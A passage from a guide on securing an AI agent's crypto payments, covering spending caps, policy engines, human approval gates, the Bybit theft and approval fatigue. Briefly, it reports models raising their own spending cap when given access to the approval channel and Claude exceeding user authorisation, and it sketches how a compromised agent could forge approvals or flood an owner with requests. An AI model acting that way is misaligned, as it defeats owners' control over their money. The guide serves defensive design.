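| Privacy | Anyone can read the rules and totals | The rules can stay private, but payments remain public |
| Effect of a bug | Can expose every account that uses the code, and owners may have to upgrade | Can expose every customer until the operator repairs it |

The account has no price feed, but the firm does not need one because its limit is a set number of USDC. A price feed would also make the account depend on whoever supplies the prices.

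Fees matter more for very small purchases. Under ERC-4337, bundlers require each request to cover at least 50,000 units of gas in overhead, plus the cost of its data. The base charge for an ordinary Ethereum transaction is 21,000. If the fee were one cent per payment (an invented figure), making all 1,800 of the firm's monthly purchases from the smart account would cost 18 dollars in fees. The reserve arrangement needs about 60 transfers a month, which would cost about 60 cents. A one-cent fee would triple what an agent pays for a half-cent record.

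How long a change takes depends mostly on how quickly the owners sign it. Safe's *Set up and use spending limits* explains that a new limit remains pending until the owners have signed it and the transaction has executed. If two owners must sign and one is on a flight, raising a cap could take a day. This delay helps against an intruder, but it also slows revocation unless the account lets a single owner revoke a permission.

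The firm's vendor list may also be commercially sensitive. Storing a permission in the contract makes the list and the caps public immediately, while a signed delegation can stay private until the agent first uses it. After that, anyone can read its conditions.

### What a faulty contract can do

ERC-4337 keeps individual accounts simple by putting shared work in the EntryPoint contract, so a flaw there can affect many wallets. *Improving UserOperation Execution Safety in EntryPoint v0.9* describes a high-severity flaw that let requests run inside a call controlled by an attacker. The practical impact was limited because few people used the public system for sharing requests at the time. Version 0.9 fixes the flaw by accepting bundles of requests only when an ordinary account submits them directly, but wallets have to upgrade to be protected.

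Some bugs block payments without putting the money at risk. Candide explains that an earlier version of Safe's allowance module could reduce the allowance even when a token transfer had failed. With an affected token, an agent could use up its daily budget without paying anyone. Version 1.0.0 reverts the whole operation if the transfer fails.

A bug in the permission check could remove the cap. Owners can reduce this risk by using contracts that independent auditors have reviewed and many other owners already use. They should also find out who can replace a contract's code, because that person could remove the limits even if the code has no bugs.

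### When to use both

A server-side limit is enough when the balance is small. The firm's trial wallet receives 20 USDC a month, so a smart account could protect at most 20 USDC and would add fees and another contract to trust. A smart account is more useful when the balance is much larger than a day's spending and a few stable rules cover most payments.

With 1,000 USDC in the agent wallet and a cap of 100 USDC a day, the firm has a good reason to use both the contract and the policy engine. The contract should enforce the simple outer limits, which are the token, the permitted recipients, the caps and the expiry date. The policy engine should enforce the rules that change often or need outside information, such as the 5 USDC limit, the weekly total, purchase mandates and checks for duplicate orders.

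The firm should keep the session key with the signer, because an agent that could read it would be bound only by the contract's looser rules. With the key there, someone who broke into the engine would still be limited by the contract's daily cap, and an attacker who found a bug in the contract's permission check would still need the engine's approval to use the key.

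## Confirmation by a human on a separate channel

The firm's rules leave a few payments for the owner to decide, mainly those to contractors and new vendors. Each of these payments waits at a confirmation gate until the owner approves it. The gate protects the firm only if the agent cannot give the approval itself, the owner sees the same payment that the signer will sign, and the owner reads it before approving.

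### One payment through the gate

Suppose the agent has prepared the 700 USDC payment to contractor B.

1. The policy engine decodes the request, finds that a rule requires approval, and stores the exact bytes without passing them to the signer. Cobo gives the agent a reference number at this point, so the agent can do other work and check the outcome later.
2. The engine notifies the owner directly. If the agent delivered the notice, it could withhold or reword it. The owner opens the approval app without following a link, because a forged notice could lead to a forged approval page.
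3. The app fetches the stored bytes from the engine and decodes them. It shows the amount, the token, the network, the full address and the name under which the owner saved that address. The agent's reason for the payment appears separately, marked as the agent's own text, because an attacker can also plant text meant for the owner.
4. The owner rejects the payment or approves it with a fingerprint. The phone then signs an approval that contains the payment's hash.
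5. The engine checks the phone's signature, compares the hash with the stored payment and applies its rules again. If everything matches, it releases the payment to the signer.
6. If the owner does not answer within 24 hours, the engine refuses the request and the agent has to submit a new one. An approval also lapses if the signer has not used it within five minutes.

Without the 24-hour time limit for approval, an owner clearing a backlog after a holiday might approve an invoice that a colleague had already paid. The right limit depends on the payment, because a contractor can wait a day to be paid but the price of a trade may change within a minute.

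The firm can simplify the procedure for the treasury by keeping the key on a hardware wallet. The owner's signature on the transaction then also serves as the approval, so there is no separate approval message to forge or reuse. The phone app suits wallets whose keys are on a server.

### An approval the agent cannot give

The agent must not be able to read a code meant for the owner, send an approval from a session it controls, or produce a message that the engine accepts as the owner's approval. In October 2026 tests, Breckenridge and colleagues at Cornell Tech and Yale found that most models could raise their own spending cap when they had access to the approval channel.

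| Channel | What would give a compromised agent the approval | What the owner sees | Does the approval fit only one payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the agent's own window | Control of the screen or the program that shows the prompt | Whatever that program displays | Only if that program ensures it |
| Emailed code | Access to the mailbox | Whatever the email includes, perhaps only the code | Only if the service issues each code for one request |
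| Authenticator code | The secret behind the codes, or a code typed on the agent's machine | Only the code | No |
| Phone app | Control of the phone, or of the process for replacing it | The decoded payment | Yes, if the phone signs the payment's hash |
| Hardware wallet | A deceived owner or a flaw in the device | The payment, as far as the device can decode it | Yes, if the device signs the transaction |

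A confirmation prompt in the agent's window can catch an honest mistake, but it is not a hard limit, because the program that displays the question and records the answer runs in the same environment as the agent.

An authenticator app computes a short code from the time and a secret it shares with the service. Access to the owner's email does not reveal the code, but the code is not tied to a particular transaction, so the same one would approve a payment of 7 USDC or 7,000 USDC. If the owner types it into a page on the agent's computer, a compromised agent could use it to approve a different request. Some password managers store the secret and fill in the code automatically, so the approval no longer happens on a device separate from the agent's computer.

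The phone app avoids these problems because it sends each approval straight to the engine, and each approval covers only one payment. Its weak point is often account recovery. If an owner who loses the phone can register a new one through an emailed link, anyone with access to the mailbox can do the same. Registering an approval device should therefore follow the same procedure as loosening the policy.

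### Circle's emailed codes

Circle emails a code for each login and another for each policy change. Both go to the same address, so the policy-change code adds little protection against someone who can already read the mailbox.

Circle now warns owners never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email and tells them to enter the codes themselves. It previously explained, in more neutral terms, that an agent with inbox access could log in for the owner and perform all wallet operations. Owners who set up a wallet under the earlier instructions should check what the agent can read.

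Circle has also lengthened the login session from 7 days to 28, so the owner handles fewer codes, but a thief can use a stolen session for longer.

Circle's *agent-wallet-policy* (2026), a set of instructions for agents, marks every command that sets or resets a policy as one for the human to run in their own terminal. An agent that follows the instructions will hand the command to the owner. But like a spending limit written in a prompt, they work only if the model follows them, so the real protection is the mailbox.

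The firm could register its wallet with an email address that only the owner opens, on a phone, and that doesn't forward to the mailbox that receives invoices. The owner should run policy commands on a computer the agent does not use, and check that the confirmation email describes the change, because with only a code, the owner could confirm a different command from the one they intended.

### What Bybit's signers approved

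An independent channel doesn't help if it shows the wrong payment. On 21 February 2025, attackers stole more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after its staff approved the transaction. The money was in a Safe smart account that required at least three signatures.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, traced the deception to altered code on Safe's website, which the attackers had reached through a Safe developer's computer. The code behaved normally for other customers. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, it worked in four steps:

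1. It saved a copy of the transfer that Bybit intended.
2. It replaced the transfer with the attackers' transaction.
3. It sent the replacement to the signer's wallet for a signature.
4. It put the original details back on the website and kept the new signature.

The replacement transaction called a function named "transfer" with an amount of zero. Its function code, a9059cbb, was the same as in the firm's contractor payment. But the function belonged to the attackers' contract, and the transaction made Safe run that contract's code as if it were the account's own. That code changed the address from which the account loads its working code, which gave the attackers' code control of the money.

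Accounts differ on how far the signers were at fault. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Bybit's chief executive, who signed last, said all the signers saw the correct address on the genuine Safe website. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved without checking the full details on the hardware device. These accounts can both be true, because the website clearly displayed false information and the accurate data sent to the signers' wallets was very hard to interpret. Rivas and colleagues note that the type of operation was one visible difference, but Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same type in January.

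They suggest that an internal service checking transactions against fixed policies might have prevented the theft. The firm's treasury rule would have refused this transaction, since it permits only transfers on the USDC contract. However, the check has to happen after the last point where someone can swap the data. If the engine approved a payment and malicious code on the owner's computer then changed it, the hardware wallet would receive bytes that the engine had not checked. The firm could make the treasury a Safe that needs two signatures, first the owner's and then the engine's. The engine would sign only after decoding the final transaction.

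### Transactions that people can read

Blind signing means approving data one cannot interpret. With clear signing, the wallet translates the transaction into ordinary language before the user approves it. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) announced a shared effort by wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation to make clear signing the default on Ethereum.

Ethereum's *ERC-7730* defines a file that tells wallets how to display a contract's functions. For the firm's contractor payment, a simplified version would contain:

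```
applies to   the USDC contract on Base
function     transfer(address to, uint256 value)
sentence     Send {value} to {to}
value        show as a token amount
to           show as an address or a trusted name
```

The wallet first checks that the file applies to this contract on this network. It then matches the function code, converts the amount and shows "Send 700 USDC to Contractor B". Ledger, the hardware wallet maker that started the standard, says its devices verify this display themselves, so altered code on the owner's computer should not be able to change the sentence.

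The owner now has to trust whoever wrote the description. Anyone can submit one to the registry that the Ethereum Foundation hosts, independent reviewers attest to its accuracy, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. An attacker might get a misleading description accepted or give a worthless token the name of a real one. The standard recommends showing full addresses beside names.

It is uncertain whether clear signing would have prevented the Bybit theft. The attackers used their own contract, so a reviewed description of it probably did not exist. The signers might have seen a warning or raw data instead of the plain sentence they expected, but this would have alerted them only if they were used to readable requests. They also needed to see a call nested inside another call. The standard can describe nested calls, but according to its text, restrictions are expected at first,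 especially on hardware wallets.

European Union rules in force since September 2019 apply a similar principle to online bank payments. The payment provider must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code stops working. An ordinary authenticator code would not meet this requirement. The firm can adopt the principle whether or not the rules cover its wallet. The payment hash goes further than the rules require because it is also specific to the network, the token and the invoice.

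### How carefully people read an agent's requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests at the time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

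A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. An experiment in the same article gives stronger evidence of carelessness. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

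The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so a person guarding their own money might do better. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result while promoting an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The study also tested commands, not payments. The exact rate may not carry over to wallets, but the result gives little support to a design that relies on dozens of quick approvals.

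People also turn off confirmation requests. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A wallet owner who tires of the requests can do something similar by raising every limit.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Many of those rejections were probably about preferences rather than danger. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a request that explains a whole decision than with one that interrupts it.

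The automatic reviewer cannot replace the owner's confirmation of large payments. In an earlier test, it let through 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had exceeded the user's authorisation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Where the firm should set its threshold

Suppose the firm's agent also starts proposing purchases of larger datasets, which the owner would pay for from the treasury. Across all its proposed payments, 15 a day exceed 1 USDC and about three a week exceed 20 USDC (both figures are invented).

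With a threshold of 1 USDC, the owner would receive 105 requests a week and see the fiftieth on the fourth day. Answering them all at 20 seconds each would take 35 minutes. With a threshold of 20 USDC, the owner would receive three requests a week and could spend five minutes on each, or 15 minutes in total. Five minutes is enough to open the invoice, compare the address and ask a colleague whether the work was done.

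A compromised agent could also stay under the lower threshold by paying 0.99 USDC at a time. The daily cap already limits that loss, so the owner's attention is better reserved for payments that could cause larger losses.

The firm also needs a rule for purchases between 5 and 20 USDC, which the agent wallet currently rejects. If the owner raises the per-purchase limit from 5 to 20 USDC, one bad purchase could cost four times as much, although the daily limit would stay at 100 USDC. If the agent seldom needs such purchases, continuing to reject them is simpler.

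Even with a high threshold, a compromised agent could send dozens of approval requests to wear the owner down. Claude Code's automatic mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The firm's engine could similarly stop accepting requests after the owner rejects three in a row or lets them expire.

The firm can also check how carefully the owner reads requests. Once a month, the approval app could show a test request that has a few wrong digits in the address and that the engine would never execute. If the owner approves it, the firm should reduce the number of requests or improve the display.

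### A delay or a second approver

A wallet can queue a payment and send it after a fixed delay unless the owner cancels it, instead of waiting for approval. The owner then needs to act only when something is wrong. But if the owner doesn't respond, the payment goes through, whereas a wallet that required approval would not send it.

During the firm's 63-hour weekend fault, a 24-hour delay would let every payment the agent requested between 18:00 on Friday and 09:00 on Sunday go through before the owner returned on Monday. A 72-hour delay would cover the weekend, but contractors would always wait three days to be paid. An attacker could also defeat a delay by blocking the notifications, whereas blocking them at a confirmation gate would only hold up the payment.

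A cancellation needs less protection than an approval, because a forged cancellation can only postpone a payment. The firm can accept cancellations by email, by phone or even from the agent. A delay suits payments that are never urgent, and also works well as an extra safeguard after an approval.

A second approver guards against a dishonest employee or a stolen phone, but adds only limited protection against inattention. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous requests independently, together they would catch about 25%, and three people just over 35%. In practice they may not act independently, because each may assume that another has checked. Bybit's signers also relied on the same website, so the attackers deceived them all with one false display.

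Two approvers help more if they use different software and check different things. For an unusually large treasury payment, one person could compare the invoice with the work delivered while the other compares the full address shown on a hardware wallet with the saved address. The payment then can't go out until the slower approver finishes. For a routine 700 USDC invoice, one attentive owner is probably enough.

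### Changing the policy itself

Wang sorts policy changes that need the owner's consent into two groups. The owner must use a fingerprint or face scan to raise a budget, widen an agent's scope or clear the address list. The owner needs only to confirm explicitly to add an address, extend an expiry date or switch off the first-payment check. For the firm, adding an address is too important for the second group because it could let a stranger receive 100 USDC a day. Bybit's signers also thought they were confirming something routine.

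To add a vendor, the owner first logs in again at the terminal, even if an earlier session is still open, because an open session shows only that someone logged in earlier. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that the attackers got past Safe's multi-factor login by stealing active session tokens.

The terminal then compares the stored policy with the proposed one and shows the difference, using an invented vendor here:

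```
AGENT WALLET POLICY              version 14 to version 15
  add recipient   Northgate Data
                  3c90e17ab5d2468f01c7e2946bd83f5a7e10c2d4
  effect          may receive 5 USDC a payment, 100 USDC a day
  other rules     unchanged
  direction       LOOSER
  starts          Monday 12:00, unless cancelled
```

The terminal has to compute the difference between the current and proposed policies itself. A summary from the agent might mention one change and leave out another, and an owner who sees the whole policy might not notice one new line among fifty. The owner's device signs a hash of both versions. If somebody changes the policy before the signed update takes effect, the old version no longer matches the policy in force, and the owner has to review the new difference.

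The old policy stays in force during the waiting period, and the engine notifies all of the owner's devices. A 24-hour wait would end on Saturday evening, when nobody would be watching. The firm could instead delay each change until noon on the first working day that begins after the request, and for at least 24 hours. The owner would then have three hours on Monday morning to cancel a change made with a stolen login. If the agent needs the vendor sooner, the owner can approve a single purchase.

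The wallet should keep that single approval separate from any change to the standing limit. MetaMask prompts the owner to set a new 24-hour outflow limit when a transaction would exceed the current one. An owner focused on getting one payment through may choose a higher limit than the agent normally needs. An attacker could also trigger the prompt with a payment slightly over the limit.

Changes that tighten the rules take effect immediately. The owner can lower a cap or remove a vendor from any registered device, and the agent can do the same through its narrowing commands. Circle requires an emailed code even for these changes, so an owner without access to the mailbox could not lower a cap in an emergency. If one edit loosens some rules and tightens others, the engine should apply the tighter rules at once and hold the looser ones. Cancelling a pending change also counts as tightening.

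The waiting period, the list of approval devices and the notification addresses are part of the policy. If the owner shortens the wait from a day to an hour, the engine should apply the change only after a day has passed. Otherwise an intruder with the owner's login could remove the delay and then raise the cap.
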